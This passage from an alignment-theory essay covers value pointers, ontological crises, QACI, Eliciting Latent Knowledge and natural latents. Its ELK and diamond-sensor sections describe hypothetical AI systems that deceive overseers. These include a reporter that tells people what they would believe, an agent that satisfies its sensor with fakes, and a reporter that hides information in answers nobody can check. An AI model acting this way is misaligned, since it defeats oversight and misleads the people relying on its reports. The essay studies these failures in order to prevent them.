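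Supporters who interpret measure as how much they care about each person can answer that the weights describe their preferences and don't imply that anyone is less real. They can add that someone who wants a finite total for infinitely many people has to care more about some than others, for the same reason that those people can't all be equally likely.

As with probabilities, this doesn't show that the weights should follow description length, or that they should be unequal in a finite world. Someone in pain at a location that takes a long description can fairly complain that their pain is as bad as anyone else's. This complaint has less force if measure is a degree of existence, because then there is less pain at that location. But that interpretation makes the same kind of claim about the world that Carlsmith rejects as soul magnetism when it concerns belief.

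### Pascal's mugger and the leverage penalty

A similar weighting appears in a puzzle about tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a stranger claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5. A preference for simple hypotheses isn't enough to justify refusing. If the stranger had promised only 10^100 lives, the offer would have little expected value as long as the story took well over 332 bits to describe. To offset a googolplex of lives, the story would have to take more than 10^100 bits, and it is far shorter than that.

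The economist Robin Hanson suggested an additional penalty. Among N people, only a few can decide the fate of all the others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be at most about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It cancels the factor of N from the lives at stake, so a bigger promise no longer makes the offer more attractive.

The penalty seems to make people impossible to convince. Suppose the stranger opens a burning gap in the sky. Someone with a prior of one in a googolplex must still be almost certain that the promise is false, because no human lifetime could supply enough evidence to overcome that prior. Yudkowsky notes that this person should pay anyway. If the gap is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and the expected gain is a billion lives. The value of paying is then proportional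 to the strength of the evidence, which seems sensible, but Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone paying while practically certain that it will do no good.

Large but ordinary stakes don't cause this difficulty. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and that about 10^11 humans have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those early humans is then around 10^(−68). About 226 bits of evidence can overcome a prior that low, and a person's eyes supply far more than that in a second.

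The leverage penalty alone doesn't make expected values finite. A 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives is worth another life, and so on forever. So Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. He imagines that each universe has an amount of "reality-fluid" equal to 2^(−K), where K is the description length of its program, and that this fluid is divided among the universe's parts. If N parts share it equally, each gets 2^(−K)/N.

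Dividing the fluid equally among N parts is close to what UDASSA does when their addresses are equally long, since each part then gets a weight of about 1/N. In an infinite universe, however, equal shares would be zero. Yudkowsky says that one would need to exclude such universes or find some other way of dividing the fluid. Weighting parts by their locating costs, as UDASSA does, is one such way.

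The leverage penalty lowers the probability that you can help N people, whereas measure-weighted welfare lowers how much each of them counts. A supporter of UDASSA who commented on Yudkowsky's idea preferred the second approach for an agent that uses a decision theory like Dai's. The supporter saw no mugging problem in it. Under this approach, the value of the stranger's promise stops growing, because all the people in a universe together can't count for more than that universe.

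But this limit is still very high compared with what one person has at stake. If our universe has a weight of 1 and an address here takes 330 bits, one person's welfare counts for about 2^(−330). If the stranger's story takes 100 bits more than our physics, and the people he promises to save fill most of his universe, together they count for almost 2^(−100). That is about 2^230 times as much as one person here, so you should probably still hand over the $5.

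The same commenter agreed that the sums could become infinite again if a single moment could be arbitrarily good. An agent that counted paperclips instead of experiences could also get an infinite sum, because nothing limits the number of paperclips. The commenter suggested that such an agent should add up the paperclips' measure instead of counting them.

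## Can an agent find what it values by the shortest pointer?

An agent that values paperclips or diamonds needs a locator for them. An ontological crisis, such as a move from atoms to quantum fields, can make its old locator useless. The agent still has its old judgments about which particular stones are diamonds, and it can work out how the new theory describes those stones. It needs a new locator that reproduces those judgments and extends them to everything else.

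Many locators would match the old verdicts on past situations, and one could take the shortest. Let w₁, …, wₙ be past situations as the new model describes them, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the old verdicts on what was diamond in each. Among all programs s with s(wᵢ) = dᵢ for every i, this rule selects the one with the smallest Length(s).

Hutter's selection rule has the same form, with camera frames in place of verdicts. But if a theory predicts the wrong frame, the next frame refutes it. Nothing the agent sees will refute a wrong locator for diamond, because its observations don't label which stones are diamonds, so the agent will pursue whatever the locator picks out.

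### Matching the old model to the new one

The provisional method that de Blanc offered in 2011 looks for the translation under which the agent's old and new models behave most alike, without measuring length. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves between states with some probability, and the state determines the chances of what the agent sees. The method searches for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one back. With a good pair, translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back gives nearly the same forecast as the new model. The score adds up the errors in these forecasts in both directions, along with the errors in what the agent expects to see.

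His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. A computer search from random maps got stuck at several different local optima. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right end. But the new middle square corresponded to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third square with probability 0.496.

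Because the corridor is symmetrical, a map that sends the middle square to the old second square ties with its mirror image, which sends it to the old third. If the agent had valued the old second square, standing in the middle would now be worth about half as much as standing on that square was. A rule that takes the shortest map would have to break this tie, and the result could depend on the reference machine, as it did for Left and Right.

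The score also depends only on how states follow one another and what the agent sees in them, so if the new model includes a fake diamond that no observation would ever reveal as fake, the best map will match it to the old model's "diamond".

At the end of the paper, de Blanc suggests instead using a single model, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having the agent generalize to the rest. One way to generalize is to choose the shortest locator that fits the known cases.

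### Carbon atoms or a sensor

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes writing a program that would fill the universe with diamond as a very difficult open problem, even if the agent has unlimited computing power. It uses the same definition of diamond as Soares. To apply the shortest-locator rule to this goal, suppose the agent has a sensor that sends a charge down a wire when a diamond is in front of it. In every past case, the sensor's output matched the old definition.

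So at least two locators fit the data. One finds carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors. The other finds the sensor and picks out whatever lies in front of it while the wire is charged. The lengths below are invented.

| Part of the locator | Bits in the atomic model | Bits in the field model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize carbon | 20 | 1,200 |
| Recognize a covalent bond | 20 | 2,000 |
| Check for four carbon neighbors | 60 | 60 |
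| **Carbon locator, total** | **100** | **3,260** |
| Find the sensor and follow it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Read the charge on the wire | 100 | 200 |
| Pick out the object in front | 300 | 300 |
| **Sensor locator, total** | **1,400** | **1,500** |

In the atomic model, "carbon" and "bond" are built-in terms, so the carbon locator is 1,300 bits shorter than the sensor locator. In the field model, the carbon locator has to define both terms using fields, which makes it longer. The sensor locator hardly changes, because it relies on positions and electric charge, which are also in the new theory. The sensor locator is now 1,760 bits shorter than the carbon locator, so the rule selects it. The agent's values have changed even though the stones are the same, and the agent has no evidence that anything went wrong.

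The sensor locator is shorter whenever the new model needs more bits to describe chemistry than to describe one device and its output. An agent that follows this locator no longer has any reason to make diamond. Some jewelers' testers measure how well a stone conducts heat, and they also respond to moissanite, a compound of silicon and carbon. If the agent's sensor works this way, moissanite is as good as diamond. It would be even easier to charge the sensor's output wire from a battery and pile gravel in front of the sensor.

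The designers could show the agent a piece of moissanite and label it "not diamond". The sensor locator would then need an exception, which would add perhaps 80 bits. After 23 different kinds of fake, the exceptions would add 1,840 bits, and the carbon locator would be the shortest again. Showing the same kind of fake twice adds nothing, since one exception covers both. The designers also have to recognize every fake themselves, so a fake that nobody can detect never gets the right label. If they trust the sensor and label some moissanite "diamond", the carbon locator needs exceptions instead.

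### Pointing at a person

Designers could point at a person instead of at diamonds, and let that person work out what is valuable. Christiano (2012) presented a goal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The first step is to collect very detailed data about a real person, including what they see and how they respond. In the summary given by *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, the second step is to define a virtual person as the simplest system that matches the data. The definition then places this virtual person in an imaginary setting where they have enormous computing power and can copy themselves. The AI adopts whatever values the virtual person would finally report. It doesn't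 have to run the simulation if it can reason about the likely result, much as we can predict roughly what a sensible friend would say.

The second step also uses the shortest-pointer rule, and four months earlier *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had described several ways it can fail. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program for the person's behavior may be a simulation of the whole universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with programs that predict what someone will type. Such a program could simulate part of the Earth, the whole Earth or the entire universe. The program that simulates the entire universe is probably the shortest, because the universe's beginning takes fewer bits to describe than the Earth does at any later time.

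Such a program would match the data perfectly, but it isn't a model of the person alone. To put the virtual person in the imaginary setting, the designers would first have to find that person in the simulated universe and replace everything the person sees. They would need another locator to do this, and the data doesn't contain one.

A second hazard is a more powerful agent that simulates the person and controls the program's output. As in the malign-prior argument, this agent could reproduce all of the person's recorded behavior, then give different answers once the virtual person starts to report values. The person being modeled might also realize that others are using the record and behave in a way that influences the result. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity might deal with one or another of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

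Others worried that a tiny mistake in specifying a mind would ruin it. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano replies that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a damaged simulation predicts badly and the observations soon rule it out. This is a good answer for accidental damage, but the observations can't rule out an imitator that predicts well on purpose. He adds that later work has mostly superseded the idea of modeling a person in a box, and that the box was never really necessary.

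### Pointing at a question and its answer

Leake, who puts everything except one universal program into the locator, has proposed a plan that points at two computer files. The plan is called QACI, which stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", according to *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* from Orthogonal, the group that publishes the research. Someone stores a question in a file. A person reads it, thinks about it for a fixed time and stores an answer in a second file. The interval is everything that happens between storing the question and storing the answer.

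The AI's goal contains the contents of both files. The AI considers possible worlds and locators, gives more weight to simpler ones, and looks for places where the question appears and the answer follows. In each place, it replaces the question with another, such as a request for a utility function, and works out what answer the person would have stored. The AI then pursues that answer. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, turned this into a mathematical definition that they believe contains most of the critical details.

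For the plan to work, the correct locators must have more total weight than the incorrect ones. *QACI the problem of blob location*, which calls the files "blobs", describes two ways this can fail. In a "naive" mislocation, the locator matches the original files, but changing the question there gives a useless result. For example, the locator might find a backup copy of the question that the person never reads, so changing it has no effect on the answer. A locator might also use a strange code that happens to decode the original question correctly but turns any new question into nonsense.

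In the other, adversarial failure, the AI or distant aliens could create fake questions and answers that are as easy to locate as possible. Suppose the real interval takes 400 bits to locate and a fake one takes 350. The fake then has 2^50 times the weight of the real one, and its "person" may be a machine that always returns a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Leake requires that the AI be unable to take over the process even if it fills almost all of the space it can reach with such fakes.

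One could accept only intervals that ended before the AI started. This would exclude the AI's own fakes, but the locator would have to identify when the AI started, and aliens could have made their fakes earlier. The diamond sensor happened to have a shorter description, whereas here the rule itself gives others a reason to make the wrong object easy to find.

### Translating into what a person would believe

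The sensor problem also arises, less obviously, when people provide the labels. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A predictor in the AI forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. That may be a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must have represented the theft somehow to forecast the video, so the designers train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

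They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two reporters do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator looks for the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If the picture in front of the camera is good enough, it answers that the diamond is safe.

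If the people who label the cases make even one mistake, the human simulator has the advantage, because it reproduces the mistake.

A penalty on length seems to favor the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain all of a person's beliefs about how the world works and a method of reasoning from them, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the human simulator's length depends on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor improves, while the translator may grow, as the description of chemistry did in the move from atoms to fields. If the human simulator takes 10 million bits, the penalty favors the translator only while the translator takes fewer. Christiano and colleagues grant that physics alone can't make the translation grow forever, but they find it plausible that translating the inner workings of neural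 networks already requires a very long description.

Ten million bits may also be far too high an estimate. If the predictor's world contains the person who watches the video, a locator can point to that person and read what they type. The locator would then need no human model of its own and could be almost as short as the one for the sensor's wire.

### Penalties other than length

The same report considers several other penalties, including one on computing time. The human simulator has to reason through a whole model of the world to answer a single question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. The penalty fails if the predictor is so large that lookups become slow, or if the training cases require little reasoning. The researchers thought it more promising than the penalty on length, because well-chosen training cases might still give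 the translator the advantage.

Another penalty applies to reporters that use the predictor's later calculations. The predictor calculates the video last, so a reporter that needs the video can't answer until then, while the translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft. The counterexample is a careful robber who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet that the robber will take it. A reporter that needs only the calculation of what people will believe can therefore answer before the translator does.

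A translator also works with only one predictor, while a human simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way, so the designers could penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator can pass this test by checking which predictor it is connected to and outputting nonsense if it isn't the expected one. The check takes few bits to specify if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

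People could also compare answers across many cases. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only for the plan where a person could see it, people have reason to suspect that the reporter is a human simulator. A more elaborate simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent, perhaps with less work than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues call this last argument far from conclusive. In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

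Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, with a counterexample for each. One family would require small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a screen might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". This test needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the predictor may not provide one. If it stores facts as sentences, adding "not" changes the stored text only slightly but can make it describe a completely different world.

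Another family of proposals would reward answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can hide information about that state in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as questions about events on the far side of the moon. The center gave prizes to some of these proposals because defeating them took additional pessimistic assumptions. The counterexamples therefore show that the methods can fail, but not that they usually would.

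The proposal closest to the diamond problem is to train a series of reporters for gradually better predictors and penalize only the length of each change. In the invented figures above, the carbon locator grows from 100 to 3,260 bits, an increase of 3,160. If the agent moved from atoms to fields through four theories, each might add 790 bits. Updating the carbon locator at each step would take fewer bits than the roughly 1,500 needed to switch to the sensor, so the agent would keep valuing diamond.

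This requires intermediate theories, and there may be none. In the center's counterexample, a predictor that calculates the Game of Life cell by cell might add a second method that follows gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid. The honest reporter would immediately need a whole new translation for the second method, even if that method had little influence at first. Adding a human simulator for that part alone may be shorter. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them. Likewise, an agent that went directly from atoms to fields would face the full 3,160 bits at once and would switch to the sensor.

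A few years after the 2021 report, EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still described the problem as open. According to that page, the most common way to find out what a model knows is some version of asking it what it thinks.

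## Are the things that are cheap to locate the things worth valuing?

An agent that follows the shortest pointer can lose track of diamond when its theory changes, because the length of a pointer depends on the theory's terms. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and AI alignment, has looked for a property of concepts that would survive such a change. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that only a short summary of any system's details matters far away from it, and that minds predicting the same world will find these summaries useful. For example, someone measuring the gas at one end of a long tank can learn a few facts about the gas at the other end, such as its temperature, but almost nothing about its individual molecules. If the hypothesis is right, people, aliens and AI systems should end up with roughly the same concepts.

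In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) also identifies these concepts with the things people care about. If he is right, an agent could carry its values into a new theory by looking for natural concepts instead of short programs.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this work, separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar concepts from the hypothesis that a certain kind of shared information describes those concepts mathematically. Minds could learn similar concepts even if this mathematical description were wrong.

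### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out the mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers instead of observing, such as the bias of a coin. Divide what an agent can observe into parts X₁, X₂ and so on. A latent Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: the parts are independent given Λ. For two parts, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
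2. Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ. In a weaker version, one only has to be able to recover Λ after losing any one of the parts.

In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures. A latent that left out one green line would fail mediation, because the pictures would still have that line in common. A latent that included one of Alice's purple lines would fail redundancy, because nobody could recover that line from Bob's picture.

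Most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and she flips it in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. She can estimate the bias from either batch to within about 0.03, so redundancy holds approximately. The parts have to be batches because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

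Carol could instead record only whether most flips in a batch came up heads. The two batches almost always agree on this, so redundancy nearly holds. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 6 percent chance that the bias is within 0.03 of one half. But the majority is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Even if Carol knows that both batches were mostly heads, a count of 950 heads in one should make her expect more heads in the other than a count of 550 would.

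### Concepts that carry over to another model

The 2025 theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. It assumes that

- they make the same predictions, so that P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both models, and
- each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural over X₁ and X₂.

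If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Her latent can be read from either X₁ or X₂, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain everything they have in common, or X₁ and X₂ would not be independent given it. Conversely, suppose Alice is guaranteed that Bob's latent will determine hers, whichever latent he chooses. He can choose X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so the guarantee holds only if X₁ determines her latent. The same argument applies to X₂, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

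The theorem tolerates small errors. If mediation fails by ε bits and redundancy by δ bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Carol's case, the coin's bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch.

This result bears on ontological crises like that of de Blanc's agent, which cared about temperature and adopted a theory without atoms. Temperature is approximately natural over well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. It can be inferred from any one chunk, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about the details of another. So if the new theory makes the same predictions about two chunks as the old one and explains everything the chunks have in common, its variables, whatever they are, must determine the temperature, even if the agent never foresaw the theory.

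However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is short or easy to find. Bob's latent might contain the temperature in a form that takes a very long program to decode. A variant of the theorem for description lengths gives a short translation, but it requires both agents to compress their observations almost as far as possible. No general method can check that they have.

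Natural latents also don't always exist. The heights of mothers and daughters are correlated, but no quantity that you could reliably determine from either height alone explains the correlation. In such a case, Alice and Bob might explain it with different latents, and the theorem would not guarantee a translation between them.

### Cheapness compared with naturalness

A thing can be cheap to locate without being natural, or natural without being cheap:

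| Thing | Locating cost | What its parts or members share |
|---|---|---|
| The first star to form | Low, given a way to recognize stars | Much, but no more than those of other stars |
| All cubic millimeters of space with prime-numbered coordinates | Low | Nothing that sets them apart from the rest of space |
| Fido, a particular dog | High | A genome, which nearly every cell contains |
| Dogs in general | High in the language of particles | Anatomy, ancestry and behavior |

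In Hutter's list of stars sorted by when they formed, the first star is number 1. The prefix-free code used earlier for numbering computers gives it 1 bit and gives a star near number 10^22 147 bits. If the weight given to a star's inhabitants depended only on this code length, those near the first star would each count 2^146 times as much as those near the later one, though nothing about the first star seems to justify the difference.

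Fido, by contrast, is a natural object that takes a long description to locate. A laboratory could read his genome from almost any of his cells, and someone who sees him today can recognize him tomorrow, but a locator that starts from the laws of physics needs an address of hundreds of bits to find him. Dogs are also a natural category, because a vet who examines one dog's heart learns a lot about the hearts of others. Physics has no terms for hearts or fur, so a definition of "dog" in terms of particles would be very long.

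A reference machine with a built-in command for dogs could cut this definition to 5 bits, but it would not change how much one dog reveals about another. More generally, both conditions for a natural latent still hold if we reversibly re-encode the record of each part, because independence doesn't depend on how we write the parts down, and we can recover from the new record anything we could recover from the old one. Naturalness therefore avoids the problem of Left and Right, the identical observers whose ranking depended on which end of the row the machine counted from.

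But naturalness depends on how one divides the world into parts. If two bits both copy the same coin toss, the result of the toss is a natural latent over them. We could instead divide the same situation into the first bit and the answer to "do the bits match?" The answer is always yes, so these parts share no information, and the toss is no longer a natural latent over them. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on at least one division, and they usually picture the parts as separate in space or time. That assumption seems reasonable for creatures like us.

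Naturalness also depends on what the agent already believes. If Carol knew the coin's exact bias from the start, she would learn nothing about one batch from the other. For an agent whose beliefs come from the universal distribution, naturalness therefore still depends on the choice of reference machine. Unlike in the case of Left and Right, however, observations can correct a bad prior here.

The two properties may be connected. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one set of objects among all possible sets. They infer that babies have mostly narrowed down the candidate meanings before they hear the word. Suppose a locator contains a general routine for finding natural latents, and the world around it contains a million of them. Choosing one then takes about 20 bits, so "dog" adds little to the description length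 once the routine is included. Natural things would then be easy to locate, but so would some unnatural things, such as the prime-numbered cells, which would take as few bits as before.

Philosophers have had a related dispute about which concepts are natural. In the conceptual spaces framework, a concept is a region in a space of qualities such as color and size. It counts as natural if anything that lies between two of its members is also a member, and if it helps a mind to economize. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) reply that such tests measure how economical a mind's concepts are, which is different from how the world divides into kinds. Their objection also applies to treating a short description as a sign of naturalness.

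### Do learning systems arrive at the same concepts?

Neural networks provide some evidence. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that different networks arrange these points in more similar ways as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

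One test of this uses captioned pictures. Researchers find a picture's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model, then count how many of the neighbors belong to the same pairs. With 1,024 pairs, chance alone gives an overlap of about 1 percent. Other tests compare the overall arrangement of points in the two models. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a perfect match.

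In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in the usual comparisons. Models that use more numbers per input get higher scores on many measures even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both flaws, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole search for the best layers each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced.

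Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and the upward trend had largely disappeared. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. As the language model's capability rose, the models agreed more on which items are close to each other, but not on how close. A comparison of video models with language models gave a similar result.

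Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove the trend in CKA because it works on a maximum over layers. They therefore consider convergence in overall arrangement an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. For instance, CKA depends on exact distances, which counting neighbors ignores.

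The agreement on neighbors is also coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to millions. With a small, fixed number of neighbors, agreement between vision and language models fell, while agreement between models of the same type stayed stable. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the number of neighbors was set at one percent of the collection, or 10,000 neighbors among a million items. Models might thus agree that a picture belongs with the dogs but disagree about which other dogs it most resembles. Such agreement would be enough for a concept like "dog", but not for finer distinctions. The paper also found that the trend toward more agreement levels off for the strongest language models.

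Other results suggest that some of the similarity doesn't come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a similarity score (CKA) of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between untrained models with random parameters. The chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe may account for part of the higher score. Even so, the result shows that models can score high because they share a design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and they were more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, than on easier ones.

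In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics formed clusters in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. If the models had converged on meanings, one would expect synonyms to cluster at least as well. The result fits better with the idea that the models learned which words tend to appear together.

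*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. The convergence is encouraging but indirect evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis. The models all learned from text, photographs and videos that people made, so they may have converged on human habits of description. None of these tests checks whether the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy, either. A more demanding test would use models that learned only from, say, the chemical signals that bacteria respond to.

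### Concepts that come from goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts because the minds are alike, not because the world favors certain concepts. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", however long it looks. The post isolates the effect of goals with a game in which a player moves a cursor around a board of 36 pixels and flips them between black and white. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. An otherwise identical player earns points for black pixels in the middle square and white pixels around the rim. If both have little memory, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim". A player with plenty of memory might form no such concepts and instead store a separate instruction for each pixel.

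A defender of the hypothesis replied that having different senses matters less as minds become more capable. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose agents with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts. On this view, narrow agents use only some of the natural concepts, and their goals and senses affect which ones.

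The board game is too narrow to refute this version. Each round also starts with random pixels, so one part of the board reveals nothing about another, and there are no natural latents to find. But the game does show that a goal can make a concept useful even if there is no other reason to form it. If some human values depend on such concepts, agents with other goals may never form them.

### The pointers problem

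In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts by observing that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, not patterns of light on the retina. They also care about how these things really are rather than about their own estimates. For example, someone may want a missing person to have lived a happy life, even if they never find out whether that happened.

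To help a person, an AI has to know what, if anything, the variables in that person's model correspond to in the world or in the AI's own model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

Asking people to choose between outcomes doesn't solve this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person won't rank that world lower. If they include news photographs of mass graves, the AI may learn only that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. Watching what people do is no better, because their choices give no evidence of how much they value the happiness of people those choices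 never affect.

His hardest case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, when there are no ghosts. The shortest-pointer rule gives a bad answer here. Some program always fits the past cases in which the person reported a ghost, and the shortest one might pick out creaking floorboards in old houses. An AI that used the rule would then try to make floorboards happy. An agent that looked for a natural latent could at least discover that the reports have no common cause of the right kind, and then ask the person what to do. People have practice with such questions because they often have to decide what still matters to them after a belief turns out to be false.

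*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as a tool for the pointers problem. If "tree" is natural in a person's model, the theorem implies that any model meeting the theorem's assumptions determines the same variable. An alien could notice that examining one tree yields information about others, even without a word for them.

But naturalness does not determine which of several natural variables a person means. A smile is natural, and so is the happiness that usually causes it. The reading of a diamond sensor leaves traces in wires, memory chips and logbooks, and may satisfy the redundancy condition better than the diamond does. The AI still needs examples or instructions to identify the intended variable, and people's mistakes in labeling examples can mislead it, as they did with short pointers.

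### Things people value that are neither cheap nor natural

The theory's usual examples are gases, coins, dogs and trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate about AI is over such values. Its proposed test cases include monogamy and consciousness.

Readers of the post suggested concepts that might fail the test, such as "chair", because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. This case looks manageable because human bodies shape all chairs, so chairs in different places share information. For example, an alien who measured the seats of a few chairs could estimate the length of a human leg.

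The boundary of "honesty" is harder to locate. An ant trap makes ants carry poison home as food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. Many people also hesitate to call an ambush in war dishonest, yet they would condemn soldiers who pretended to surrender. One commenter argued that the word has a moral judgment built into it, as "pest" and "contamination" do. If so, an agent with different values could know all the facts about an ambush without drawing the line between honest and dishonest where people draw it. A defender can answer that Wentworth's claim is about the inputs to human values, such as speakers, listeners and beliefs, which may be natural even if the judgment about them is not. The AI would then have to learn the judgment separately.

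Individual things raise a different difficulty. Someone may treasure the ring their grandmother wore and not want an exact replica. If the two rings get mixed up and no trace remains to show which is which, the owner can still want the original. No information in the present world distinguishes it from the replica, so its identity isn't natural, and a locator that starts from physics can find it only with a long address for the grandmother and a rule for following her ring through time.

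Pain that leaves no trace seems similar, but here the defender has a good reply. If an animal suffers and dies alone, and nothing later depends on what it felt, its pain won't be in any summary of the information that matters far away, yet it is no less bad. The defender can reply that only the general kind has to be natural. Animals share the mechanisms of pain, so an agent can learn what pain is from some of them and care about every instance, including those it will never detect, without needing an address for each one.

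This reply doesn't help the owner of the ring, who cares about one object and not about a kind. The owner could point out that, given them and their memories, "the ring my grandmother wore" takes few bits to locate, and the bits needed to find the owner are the same for everything they value. People do tend to care more about what is close to them, but the buttons on the owner's coat take just as few bits to locate, and the owner would happily replace those.
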